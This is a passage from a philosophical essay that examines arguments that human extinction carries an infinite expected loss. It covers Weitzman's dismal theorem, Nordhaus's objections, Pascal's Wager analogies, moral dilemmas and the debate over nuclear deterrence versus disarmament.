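Thorstad's simple model gave the future a finite expected length because it treated the risk of extinction as constant and known. But suppose someone knows only that the risk per century, r, is constant, and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of surviving n centuries is then the average of (1 − r)ⁿ over all those values:

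∫ (1 − r)ⁿ dr, from 0 to 1, = 1/(n + 1).

Humanity has one chance in two of surviving one century, one in three of surviving two, and one in 101 of surviving a hundred. The expected number of centuries it survives is the sum of these chances, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit, so the expected number is infinite.

This happens even though every possible value of r above zero gives a finite expected future, and r has no chance of being exactly zero. The cause is the very small values of r. A risk of one in a trillion gives an expected future of nearly a trillion centuries, and as r falls further, the expected future lengthens as fast as the chance of so low a risk shrinks. If humanity survives one century, the chance of dying out in the next falls from 1/2 to 1/3, because a world that has survived is more likely to be one of the safer ones. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon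 Laplace used the same calculation to estimate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow.

So a person can be very pessimistic about this century and still expect the future to last infinitely many centuries on average. But the sum grows extremely slowly. The first hundred centuries contribute about 4.2 to it, and the first million only about 13.4. If physics ended all life after a trillion centuries, the expected number would be about 27. The result also depends on beliefs about tiny risks. If r is equally likely to take any value from one in a million to 1, the expected number of centuries is a little under 13. If small values of r are less likely than large ones, with a probability density of 2r, the expected number is exactly 1.

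These totals would be much larger if later centuries were worth more than earlier ones, but any limit on the length of the future would still keep them finite. Nobody has evidence about the probability that the risk will be permanently below one in a million per century. Because the answer changes from 1 to infinity depending on what one assumes about that probability, it is a poor basis for a moral prohibition.

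### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The best-known result of this kind is the "dismal theorem" in Weitzman's (2009) *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. It combines a common assumption about how much people dislike poverty with an argument that nobody can rule out extreme damage.

Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting the damage from climate change, and let present consumption be 1. Weitzman used the utility function

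U(C) = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η),

where η measures aversion to risk. He thought 2 a plausible value for it, which makes utility −1/C. Halving consumption lowers utility from −1 to −2, and reducing it to a hundredth lowers utility to −100. There is no lower limit as consumption approaches zero. Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is 1/C², so it rises even faster. To people living on a hundredth of present consumption, a little extra would be worth 10,000 times what it is worth now.

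The theorem also needs a "fat-tailed" distribution, in which the probability of an outcome falls more slowly than exponentially as the outcome gets more extreme. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2011) shows how much this can matter by comparing a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C, but the chance of at least 10°C is about 0.00007% under the thin-tailed distribution and 1.4% under the fat-tailed one.

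Weitzman argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when we have to learn from limited evidence. In his model, the growth of consumption varies around a known average, but nobody knows how widely. If the spread were known, growth might follow a normal distribution, which has thin tails. With finitely many observations, we must instead average over many possible spreads, including some far larger than the best estimate. This gives a Student's t distribution, whose tails shrink only as a power of the distance from the centre. More data raise the power but never make the tails thin. The unknown risk of extinction worked in much the same way, because uncertainty about a parameter made extreme outcomes more likely than any single estimate of it would suggest.

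Suppose consumption falls to e^(−x) of its present level, and the probability density of x shrinks as x^(−10). With η at 2, marginal utility rises to e^(2x) times its present level. Between x = 50 and x = 100, the density falls by a factor of about a thousand, while marginal utility rises by a factor of more than 10⁴³. With a higher power, marginal utility would still rise faster than the density falls once x was large enough. Expected marginal utility is therefore infinite, so people today should be willing to give up any amount of consumption for one extra guaranteed unit in the future.

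But at x = 50, people would be living on less than a billionth of a trillionth of what they consume now, and they would have starved long before that. Weitzman dealt with this by adding a floor, a level of consumption below which people die, and giving death a fixed utility. He linked the floor to what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If they value a life at a hundred times a year's consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and at a thousand times it is about 0.1%. He thought the value of civilization, or of life on Earth, might require a much higher multiple.

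With any such floor, the expectation is finite, and the theorem shows that it grows without limit as the value placed on survival does. So the theorem can't be used to derive an infinite expected loss from a catastrophe of fixed, finite badness. Without the floor, the expectation diverges even though every positive level of consumption has finite utility, as in the St Petersburg gamble. But zero consumption then has a utility of −∞, so anyone who equates extinction with zero consumption has assumed from the start that extinction is infinitely bad.

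### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, accepted that Weitzman had raised an important point about the choice of probability distributions. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed his criticisms the following year.

Nordhaus's first objection in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010) was to the utility function. In his example, an asteroid has a minute chance of hitting the Earth and reducing consumption to zero, and we could deflect it for $10 trillion. If zero consumption has a utility of −∞, we should pay, whether the chance is one in ten billion or one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic, since societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive. He suggested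 treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

He also showed that a fat tail alone does not make expected marginal utility infinite. In his simplified model, the probability density of very low consumption c shrinks as cᵏ, and expected marginal utility is finite whenever k + 1 is greater than η. The result therefore depends on risk aversion as well as the distribution. It also depends on which quantity follows the power law. Nordhaus applied it to consumption, whereas Weitzman applied it to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapse far more likely.

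To find out which was more realistic, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. In about 1.1% of his observations, output per person fell by more than half over a decade. He estimated that the most extreme falls were too rare to make the expectation diverge unless η was about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally find. This is useful evidence about national disasters, but a ruined country can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them. We can therefore learn little from it about the collapse of the whole world economy, which has never happened.

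Nordhaus also proposed an upper limit on warming. Records from Antarctic ice show that temperature and carbon dioxide have risen and fallen together for 400,000 years. Carbon dioxide causes warming, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the raw relationship overstates how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore used it as a ceiling, which he put at around 12°C for each doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already answered this kind of objection. Even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm such temperatures would do. In a standard model of climate damage, warming of 10°C costs only 19% of world output. If that happened in two centuries, it would be equivalent to reducing annual growth from 2% to 1.9%. Weitzman reasonably found it hard to believe that the damage would be so small.

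Nordhaus's most important objection for the infinite-loss argument is that the theorem does not include policies. If asteroids posed an infinite expected loss but we could do nothing about the largest ones, those asteroids would have no bearing on what we should do. To forbid an act, one must show that it makes the expected loss infinitely worse, and an infinite total does not establish that.

### Weitzman's reply

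Nordhaus had complained that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over countless infinitely bad possibilities. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) answered that there were only about half a dozen other serious candidates, such as pandemics, asteroids and runaway computer systems, and that each might deserve its own rough calculation. He agreed that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a climate catastrophe. His main reply was that the infinity is easy to remove by cutting off the tail or putting a floor under utility, but the number that replaces it is very large and depends heavily on where one sets the cutoff or floor.

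His own floors illustrate the problem, since moving from 1% of present consumption to 0.1% raises the greatest possible marginal utility from 10,000 times its present level to a million times. Nobody knows which floor is right, and observations of ordinary years will not settle it. Weitzman also pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own models. If that function gives absurd answers at low consumption, Nordhaus's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of function.

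Later work supports part of this. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues worked out which utility functions keep a cost-benefit analysis from depending so heavily on the assumed distribution. *High Impact, Low Probability* (2011) put fat-tailed distributions into a model of the climate and economy. Its welfare estimates depended strongly on the extremes, but under some plausible assumptions they also depended on how much people discount the future. Discounting could not have affected the estimates if an infinite loss had determined them.

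Rendall concludes that Weitzman meant only that a catastrophe could be bad enough for a small chance of it to dominate our decisions, not that it would be infinitely bad. This seems right. Weitzman compared action on climate change to fire insurance. If one adviser says a house needs full cover and an equally credible one says it does not, the owner should not decide by tossing a coin.

Rendall gives an example in which insurance worth $500,000 in a fire costs $200 a year. One adviser puts the yearly chance of fire at one in 10,000, and another puts it at one in 1,000. An owner who thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right should value the insurance at about $230 a year and buy it. An owner who relied on the first adviser alone would value it at only $50 and refuse it. The calculation shows why we may act on a theory we think is probably false, but it works only because the loss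 is finite. If both advisers' estimates were ten times lower, the insurance would be worth $23 and the owner should not buy it.

Rendall nevertheless favours a strict rule about extinction, adapted from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that when humanity is at stake, we should act on well-grounded fears rather than equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall thinks we would get better results by ruling out gambles with the apocalypse than by weighing each one, because people might otherwise take them too lightly. To avoid paralysis, he would apply the rule only to a few truly apocalyptic risks, such as thermonuclear war. His argument is a sensible case for a rule of thumb, but because it rests on the results of following the rule, it does not imply that every extinction risk is wrong in itself.

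### A future with no expected value

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the expected value of the future may also be undefined, neither finite nor infinite, even if every possible future contains only a finite amount of value. He starts from three assumptions: a life counts equally no matter when it is lived, the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of the lives in it, and we should compare risky options by their expected values.

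The Pasadena game, a variation on St Petersburg that Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced in 2004, shows how an expected value can fail to exist. The player again tosses a coin until it lands heads, on toss n. If n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n, and if n is even, the player loses that amount. Multiplying each result by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The terms add up to about 0.69 in this order, but nothing about the game makes one order correct. Because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms to minus infinity, adding them in a different order can give any total.

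Wilkinson first considers whether someone might play such a game in the distant future. Even a tiny chance of this would leave the overall expected value undefined. But he admits that we may know enough to assign this zero probability, and he relies mainly on a model of how life might spread through space.

In the model, life forms separate clusters, perhaps in different galaxies. As the universe expands, they drift too far apart for a disaster in one to reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found a new one, and the chance of founding one is at least as great as the chance of dying out. If the two chances are equal, every cluster will eventually die out, so the total amount of life is certain to be finite. But the expected number of clusters stays the same forever, because the few lineages that last a long time tend to contain many clusters. Adding up that constant number over endless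 time gives an infinite expected total.

Wilkinson's model avoids the objection that a lasting risk of extinction makes the future finite. Each cluster always faces a risk, but the risk to life as a whole falls as clusters multiply. Ng's limit on growth is a harder problem for the model, because new clusters need matter, and the matter we can reach may be finite. Wilkinson replies that we do not know that endless growth is impossible, and that even a small probability that his model is correct makes the expected loss infinite. Like other appeals to unknown physics, this reply depends on multiplying a small probability by infinity.

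Wilkinson also allows that life in the clusters may be mostly miserable. For simplicity, he gives good and bad futures equal chances. The good ones contribute +∞ to the expected value and the bad ones −∞, so the sum is undefined, even when more ordinary futures are included. No option would then be better than any other on ordinary expected value theory, whatever its risk of extinction.

This is a problem for the infinite-loss argument. If only good futures could be so vast, extinction would carry an infinite expected loss. But if terrible futures could be equally vast, extinction would also prevent an infinite expected amount of misery, and the expected loss is undefined. Wilkinson argues that a stronger version of expected value theory may still be able to rank our options, without requiring us to care less about the future or be averse to risk, so he does not accept that they are all incomparable.

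### The argument from ruin

Another argument against taking extinction risks doesn't rely on infinite value. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare humanity to a gambler who stops playing only after losing everything. Anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. They conclude that we must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". For this reason, they would severely restrict genetically modified crops, but not nuclear power, because they consider its possible harms more limited and better understood.

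The mathematics is simple. If each trial carries the same risk p, the probability of surviving n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which approaches zero as n grows, however small p is. With a risk of one in 10,000, the chance of surviving 10,000 trials is about 37%, and the chance of surviving 100,000 is about one in 22,000. In *Risky Business*, a shorter version of the case, Read and Burnham call ruin "a statistical certainty" if the dangerous action continues. Someone who jumps from a two-storey building may survive, they point out, but not if they keep doing it.

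Taleb and his colleagues also make a version of the infinite-loss argument. They reason that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. But their main point is that repeated risks eventually make extinction certain, and if so, extinction now does not destroy an eternal future.

The argument from repetition is stronger, but it applies to a policy of taking the same risk forever. A single risk of one in 10,000 is not equivalent to certain ruin, since anyone who takes it only once has a 99.99% chance of surviving it. Taleb and colleagues answer that if one such risk seems reasonable, the next will too. That is a good warning against judging each risk separately, but we could also set a limit on the total risk we accept and stop when we reach it. Very small risks may not add up to much even over a long time. A yearly risk of one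 in a trillion, repeated for a billion years, comes to only about one in a thousand.

Nor does the risk have to stay constant. Let p₁ be the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second year for those who survive the first, and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

As long as no single risk is 1, this product is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the sum is 2%, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 98%. Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on give an even chance of surviving for ever. But risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, as in the example of the unknown risk, fall too slowly for their sum to be finite, so extinction is certain, even though the expected time before it is infinite.

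People who want humanity to last should therefore try to make the risk fall quickly enough, which may mean taking a risk now. Suppose humanity faces a constant extinction risk of 0.1% a year but could carry out a project that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If the project succeeds, the yearly risk will start at 0.1% and halve every year. Extinction is eventually certain if the risk stays constant, so the project raises the chance of surviving for ever from zero to nearly 99%. A ban on every act that might cause extinction would rule out the project.

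## What happens when every option carries some extinction risk?

People can obey a ban on taking extinction risks only if at least one of their options carries no such risk. Suppose that a new disease threatens to kill everyone, and the world's laboratories have time to produce only one of two vaccines. With vaccine A, there is a 10% chance that humanity will die out. With vaccine B, the chance is 0.1%. Let survival have a value of 100 in either case, and extinction a value of −∞. The expected values are

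A: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−∞) = −∞

B: 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × (−∞) = −∞.

Anyone would choose vaccine B, but the calculation gives no reason to. Making neither vaccine would have the same expected value, −∞, even if it made extinction certain. If extinction instead had a value of minus one million, A would have an expected value of −99,910 and B about −900, so B would be the better choice, in line with common sense.

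If two options each carry some chance of an infinite loss and no chance of an infinite gain, they have the same expected value, however different the chances are. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) lists this among the problems with ranking options by expected value. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson discuss the same problem with an infinite good, where a 0.9 chance of getting it has the same expected value as a 0.1 chance. They write that we should clearly prefer the 0.9 chance, and that probability should matter more when the stakes are so much higher.

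The tie is especially awkward for Schell, who thought that disarmament could make a nuclear holocaust less likely but never impossible. If he meant his "fraction of infinity" literally, a disarmed world would have the same expected value as a heavily armed one, because both would carry some risk of extinction.

### Why no option is free of risk

Leaving a dangerous machine switched off does not prevent an asteroid strike, a volcanic eruption or a new disease. The expected value of a choice includes every possible outcome, whatever its cause, so these dangers count against doing nothing as much as against any other option. This background risk may be very small, but it is above zero, so the infinite-loss argument still applies.

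Many philosophers would go further and say that a rational person never gives a probability of zero to anything that is logically possible. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, calls this requirement regularity and quotes three earlier writers on statistics who advise keeping the mind "open, or at least ajar". One argument for regularity is that someone who gives zero probability to a possibility will accept a set of bets that might lose money and cannot make any.

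Regularity helps defenders of the infinite-loss argument by guaranteeing that the acts they oppose have some chance of causing extinction, but it guarantees the same about every other act. Even a decision to stay in bed has some chance of causing extinction, because it is logically possible that it will set off a chain of events that ends the species.

### Everything forbidden, or everything allowed

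The answer depends on which moral rule is applied to the infinite expected loss. The argument's fourth premise is an absolute rule that any act with an infinite expected loss is impermissible, whatever the alternatives. If every option carries some extinction risk, this rule makes every option impermissible, including refraining from a risky act.

Under the usual maximising rule, an act is permissible if no alternative has a higher expected value. All the options tie at −∞, so the rule permits every one of them, including deliberately starting a nuclear war.

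Either way, the options all get the same verdict. *Infinite Ethics* (Bostrom 2011) calls a similar result "infinitarian paralysis". Bostrom considers a universe that already contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, where nothing we do can change the total amount of happiness or misery. A theory that judges acts by those totals implies that it makes no moral difference whether we relieve a famine or cause one, and Bostrom presumes that even its most hardened supporters would not accept that. His case differs from the infinite-loss argument in that its infinities lie mostly beyond our reach, whereas the argument concerns something we might destroy.

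Bostrom also points out a way to avoid the problem when the infinite value comes from a person's own preferences. Someone who refuses to give up everything for a tiny chance of Heaven may not want Heaven infinitely much. Similarly, people who would pay to replace vaccine A with vaccine B evidently do not treat extinction as −∞ in their own decisions. This does not help those who think extinction is infinitely bad whatever anyone prefers, for example because it would destroy an endless series of good lives. They need another explanation of why B is the better choice.

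### Can morality forbid everything?

A defender of the absolute rule might accept that every option is impermissible. The principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do something impossible, does not by itself refute this position. Suppose a government must either keep its nuclear weapons or give them up, and both are impermissible. It can obey either ban by taking the other option, so each duty is possible to fulfil on its own, even though the government cannot fulfil both.

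To reach a contradiction, the critic also needs agglomeration, the principle that if people have a duty to do one thing and a duty to do another, they have a duty to do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* sets out the full argument. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, most philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas accept that "ought" implies "can" and reject agglomeration.

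The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an argument that is harder to escape. Its premises are that no act can be both required and forbidden, and that a duty to do something is also a duty to do whatever inevitably goes with it. The government has a duty not to keep its weapons. It can't fulfil that duty without giving them up, so it is required to give them up, even though doing so is also forbidden.

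Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, offers a solution by distinguishing two senses of "obligatory". An act is weakly obligatory if every alternative is impermissible, and strongly obligatory if it is also permissible itself. When every option is impermissible, giving up the weapons is only weakly obligatory, which is consistent with its being wrong. Vallentyne gives the example of a club whose rules absolutely forbid breaking a promise. A member who has made two conflicting promises will break the rules whatever she does, yet the rules are coherent. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, had already argued that the case for ruling out situations where every act is forbidden is much weaker than the case for ruling out situations where two incompatible acts are both obligatory.

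Vallentyne thinks the real dispute is about what makes an act good enough. Earl Conee argued that morality requires only what people do in the morally best lives they could lead. Some life must be at least as good as the others, so this comparative standard always leaves something permissible. Under a non-comparative standard, an act might be good enough only if it breaks no moral constraint, and every available act may break one. Vallentyne concludes that the choice between these standards is a moral question that logic cannot settle.

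The absolute rule does not compare options. It permits an act only if the act leaves no chance of extinction, so it forbids every option when all of them carry some risk. A defender of the infinite-loss argument can reply that the problem is our situation, not the rule. This reply is coherent, and probably the best one available. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will be killed, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Some philosophers believe that she does wrong whatever she does. The defender could say that humanity is in a similar position.

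But Sophie's situation is horrifying partly because it is so unlike ordinary life, whereas the absolute rule would put people in a dilemma with every choice, even what to have for breakfast. Some philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas are possible, such as Alan Donagan, make an exception for people trapped by their own wrongdoing, like someone who knowingly makes two conflicting promises. That exception might cover the risk from nuclear weapons, which humans built, but not the risk from asteroids, which is nobody's fault.

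The rule also no longer gives a reason to prefer one option to another. If deploying missiles and dismantling them are equally wrong, a campaigner cannot persuade a government to dismantle them by proving that deployment is wrong. The campaigner must argue that deployment is more dangerous, which supporters of the missiles were always willing to debate.

Defenders can add a rule that when every option is impermissible, one should choose the option with the lowest extinction risk. Sophie has a compelling reason to save one child instead of losing both, so some choices are worse than others even in a dilemma. The rule correctly selects vaccine B, but it does so by comparing 10% with 0.1%, without using the infinite expected loss. Anyone who adopts the rule must also give up Schell's claim that the possibility of extinction and the certainty of it are morally the same.

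### The coin and the lottery ticket

Critics first found this flaw in Pascal's Wager, an argument about gaining something infinitely good. Pascal reasoned that trying to believe in God has infinite expected value, because God might exist and would then give believers an infinite reward. He took the expected value of refusing to be finite, so he concluded that a rational person should try to believe. Antony Duff objected in 1986 that this conclusion does not follow, and Hájek developed the objection.

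Suppose you toss a fair coin and resolve to believe in God only if it lands heads. If it lands tails, you will refuse, which has some finite expected value f. The expected value of this plan is

½ × ∞ + ½ × f = ∞,

the same as that of trying to believe outright. Hájek and Jackson work out a version with a lottery of a million tickets, in which you resolve to believe only if ticket number one wins:

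1/1,000,000 × ∞ + 999,999/1,000,000 × f = ∞.

Decision theorists call such plans mixed strategies because they use chance to choose between two courses of action. Pascal's premises give no reason to prefer belief to any of these plans.

The problem arises even without a coin or a ticket. A person who ignores the question and goes for a beer may still end up believing in God, and so may someone who practises devil worship to avoid believing. As long as the chance is above zero, both actions have infinite expected value, and so does everything else anyone might do. Hájek traces both the Wager's appeal and its failure to the fact that any positive probability multiplied by infinity gives infinity. This let Pascal ignore how probable God's existence is, but it also meant he could not distinguish a good chance of salvation from a negligible one.

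If human extinction is infinitely bad, any option that leaves some chance of it has an expected value of −∞. Suppose, contrary to what we know about background risk, that humanity would be perfectly safe as long as nobody ever built a certain machine. Tossing a coin to decide whether to build it would have an expected value of −∞, and so would building it only if a particular lottery ticket won. Leaving it unbuilt would have a finite value, so the infinite-loss argument would seem to recommend only that. But a government can only decide not to build the machine. It cannot be certain that it or its successors will keep to that decision. If there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that someone will build the machine anyway and that it will kill everyone, deciding not to build it also has an expected value of −∞.

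Bradley Monton defended Pascal by arguing that if it was rational to toss the coin once, it is rational to toss it again after tails, and that someone who keeps tossing will eventually get heads and believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* describes a reply by Robertson, who replaced the coin with a series of dice with four sides, then nine, then sixteen, and so on, which makes the chance of ever believing only one half.

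Even if Monton's defence works for Pascal's wager, it would not help us compare extinction risks. The defence relies on the claim that people who start with different chances of believing will all end up believing. Humanity would almost certainly die out if it repeatedly took a 10% extinction risk, and also if it repeatedly took a 0.1% risk. That gives us no reason to distinguish between the two risks unless we also care how long humanity lasts.

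Another defender of the Wager, George Schlesinger, proposed that when several acts have infinite expected value, we should choose the one most likely to win the prize. Hájek found this plausible, but pointed out that it is a new principle that Pascal's argument doesn't contain. Choosing the lowest extinction risk when every option has an infinite expected loss also requires a new principle.

### When there is infinite good on the other side

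None of the options so far had any chance of an infinitely good outcome. Now suppose an act has a 1% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of bringing about an endless good future. The good future contributes 0.01 × ∞, which is ∞, and extinction contributes −∞. Their sum, ∞ − ∞, is undefined. It can't be 0, even though the two chances are equal, because adding 5 to ∞ leaves ∞. If ∞ − ∞ were 0, then (∞ + 5) − ∞ would also be 0, although it should be 5.

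Changing the probabilities makes no difference. An act with a 98% chance of an endless good future and a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction has no expected value either. Tarsney observes that such an act cannot be compared with any other, even one certain to bring a modest finite benefit. The absolute rule no longer forbids the act, because its expected value is undefined rather than −∞. The maximising rule permits it, because no alternative has a higher expected value. Opponents of the infinite-loss argument can therefore defeat it by finding a small chance that the act will produce an infinite good, much as critics of Pascal's wager imagine rival gods who offer their own rewards.

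People who doubt that anything is infinitely valuable may not escape these problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this difficulty "Pascal's Revenge." If you give Pascal's premises even a tiny probability of being true, that probability multiplied by infinity is still infinity, so all your acts still have infinite expected value. If you also give some probability to a source of infinite loss, all their expected values are undefined. The same reasoning applies to someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that extinction is infinitely bad.

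The absolute rule's verdict also depends on the choice of zero point. One can represent the loss of an endless good future by assigning 100 to survival and −∞ to extinction, as in the vaccine example, or by assigning 0 to extinction and ∞ to the endless future. On the second scale, both vaccines have an expected value of ∞, assuming that survivors would go on to have such a future. They still tie, but neither has an infinite expected loss, so the rule permits both. Where one puts the zero is usually a matter of convenience, as it is with temperature, and it is hard to believe that moving it could make an act permissible.

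A defender might reply that a loss is always relative to something, and that 100 represents what humanity would have if it were certain to survive. But nobody can guarantee humanity's survival, so it seems more reasonable to measure what an act puts at risk against what would happen if people did something else.

Finite benefits cannot decide between two options that both risk an infinite loss. Leben suggested that they could, because the infinite losses from building AI and from not building it cancel. Both options do have an expected value of −∞, but adding a finite benefit to one of them leaves it at −∞. Subtracting one loss from the other doesn't help either, because ∞ − ∞ is undefined. Bostrom criticises a similar hope that far-fetched chances of infinite good and infinite harm will balance out. The probabilities would have to match perfectly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and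 beyond", and our rough guesses are very unlikely to match that closely.

### Counting only the added risk

The most natural reply is that background risk should not count. Humanity faces a risk from asteroids whether or not it runs a particle collider, so that risk is no objection to leaving the collider off. Ng built this idea into his definition of extreme caution as refusing to do anything that may reduce humanity's chance of survival. The idea also fits the argument's second premise, which is about the chance that an act will cause extinction.

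Some decision theorists have proposed a way to calculate with differences. Instead of working out an expected value for each option, one compares the two options in each possible situation, multiplies the difference by the probability of that situation, and adds up the results. If humanity would die out under either option, we can say that the difference is zero. (We have to stipulate this, because −∞ minus −∞ is otherwise undefined.)

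Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that a large asteroid is heading for Earth. In one example, a government is deciding whether to run a collider that has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth. In another, it is deciding whether to build a system of nuclear rockets that would certainly deflect the asteroid but has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing an accident that kills everyone. The table shows the difference that running the collider or building the rockets would make.

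| Situation | Running the collider | Building the rockets |
|---|---|---|
| An asteroid is coming (0.1%) | 0 | +∞ |
| There would be a fatal accident (one in a billion) | −∞ | −∞ |
| Neither | a finite gain | a finite cost |
| Expected difference | −∞ | undefined |

The reply works for the collider. Running it exposes humanity to every danger it would face with the collider off, plus one more. The asteroid risk is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the government should leave the collider off. The options are no longer all impermissible or all permissible.

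This method fails for the rockets, because building them would prevent extinction by asteroid but could cause extinction by accident. The sum therefore contains both +∞ and −∞ and is undefined, even though building the rockets would make extinction a million times less likely.

Strictly speaking, the reply may fail for the collider too, because physicists might learn something from it that one day saves humanity from another danger. This is unlikely, but someone who objects to the collider because of a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident cannot dismiss a similar chance of saving humanity merely because it is small. If we count both chances, the expected difference for the collider is undefined as well.

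The defender could instead compare the total extinction risk of each option and forbid any act that makes the total higher than it needs to be. This is perhaps the most natural reading of Ng's definition. Running the collider would be wrong because it would raise the total very slightly above 0.1%. The government should build the rockets, since they would lower the total from 0.1% to one in a billion. Both verdicts are at least intelligible, but the rule no longer implies that people may never take a chance of extinction, since it requires the government to take one. The defender also has to explain why people should give up every finite benefit to avoid the slightest increase in risk, and can't appeal to an infinite expected loss, because both options have one.

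Alternatively, the defender could say that we must never cause extinction, but need not always prevent it. One advantage is that people can normally obey a ban on causing something by doing nothing. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* suggests that the debate about dilemmas could depend on whether there can also be an absolute prohibition on allowing something. If there cannot, the risk of an asteroid causing extinction does not make it impermissible to do nothing.

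This version avoids the collapse but has serious drawbacks. It forbids building the rockets even if the asteroid is 99% likely to hit, because building them might cause extinction, whereas not building them would only allow it. Calling the ban a moral constraint also doesn't solve the problem with small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out that a tiny chance of violating an extremely weighty constraint can dominate a decision just as a tiny chance of an enormous loss can. It is also unclear what would count as doing nothing for a country that already has missiles on alert.

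### Deterrence against disarmament

Schell and Goodin wrote about a choice with the same structure as the one about the rockets. In the 1980s, the United States could keep its nuclear weapons to deter the Soviet Union, or it could give them up. A country that keeps them may mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch its missiles. Disarmament removes that danger but may create others. A Soviet Union that no longer feared American retaliation might attack China, or it might threaten the United States and provoke a hurried rearmament. Even if these events are very unlikely, disarmament has an infinite expected loss as long as they are possible and could lead to extinction.

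So both policies have an expected value of −∞, as Nelson found in a model of the same choice. Counting only the risk that each policy adds does not help, because each adds risks that the other avoids. Goodin avoided this problem by maintaining that disarmament would rule out all-out nuclear war. If disarmament would only make such a war less likely, one has to compare probabilities.

McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, made that comparison without assigning infinite value to anything. He argued that a large nuclear war would be much worse than Soviet domination. It would be worse for people in the countries that fought it, since most of them would probably die, and most people find life under an oppressive government worth living. It would probably be worse for people elsewhere too. Above all, it might end the human species, though McMahan accepted that most scientists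 thought this unlikely. He considered it "of the utmost moral importance" that future generations exist, and thought their existence mattered more than their freedom from Soviet rule, which could not be expected to last forever.

He believed deterrence had a significant chance of leading to nuclear war within about thirty years. Each side was developing weapons that could destroy the other's missiles on the ground, which gave both a reason to strike first. False alarms were disturbingly frequent. Deterrence also encouraged other countries to acquire nuclear weapons, and it kept the two sides afraid of each other. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons and relied on strong conventional forces, the Soviet Union would have no reason to strike first in self-defence, and an accidental Soviet launch would not lead to retaliation.

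McMahan conceded that disarmament would make Soviet domination more likely, because the Soviet Union could then make nuclear threats. But such threats might drive the United States and others to build new arsenals, and the Soviet Union would struggle to control a large and hostile country even if it won. He judged that the chance of domination would not rise by significantly more than the chance of war would fall. Since war was much worse, disarmament was the better policy.

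One can dispute nearly every step of this argument, and McMahan explained where it was vulnerable. If nuclear war were very unlikely under deterrence, disarmament would remove little risk, and the increased risk of domination might well outweigh that benefit. An infinite loss would make such questions pointless, because halving the probability of war, or multiplying it by ten, would leave the expected value of both policies at −∞.

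The philosopher Gregory Kavka compared the same probabilities and reached the opposite conclusion. He proposed that when people can rank two disasters and their probabilities but cannot reliably quantify them, they should choose the policy most likely to avoid both. The following probabilities are purely illustrative.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
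| Deterrence | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 6% | 7% |

Kavka's principle favours deterrence, because the total chance of disaster is 6% under deterrence and 7% under disarmament. McMahan's favours disarmament, because disarmament makes the worse disaster four percentage points less likely and the lesser one only five points more likely. McMahan also questioned whether Kavka's principle supported deterrence. If the chance of Soviet domination under deterrence were 3% instead of 1%, the total for deterrence would be 8%, and Kavka's principle would favour disarmament too. Without reliable figures, nobody could say which policy was more likely to avoid both disasters.

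McMahan's principle seems better than Kavka's when only one of the two disasters could end the species, because Kavka's gives no extra weight to the worse disaster. But McMahan's principle leaves open how much extra risk of domination is worth accepting for a given reduction in the risk of war. Answering that requires a rough estimate of how much worse the war would be.

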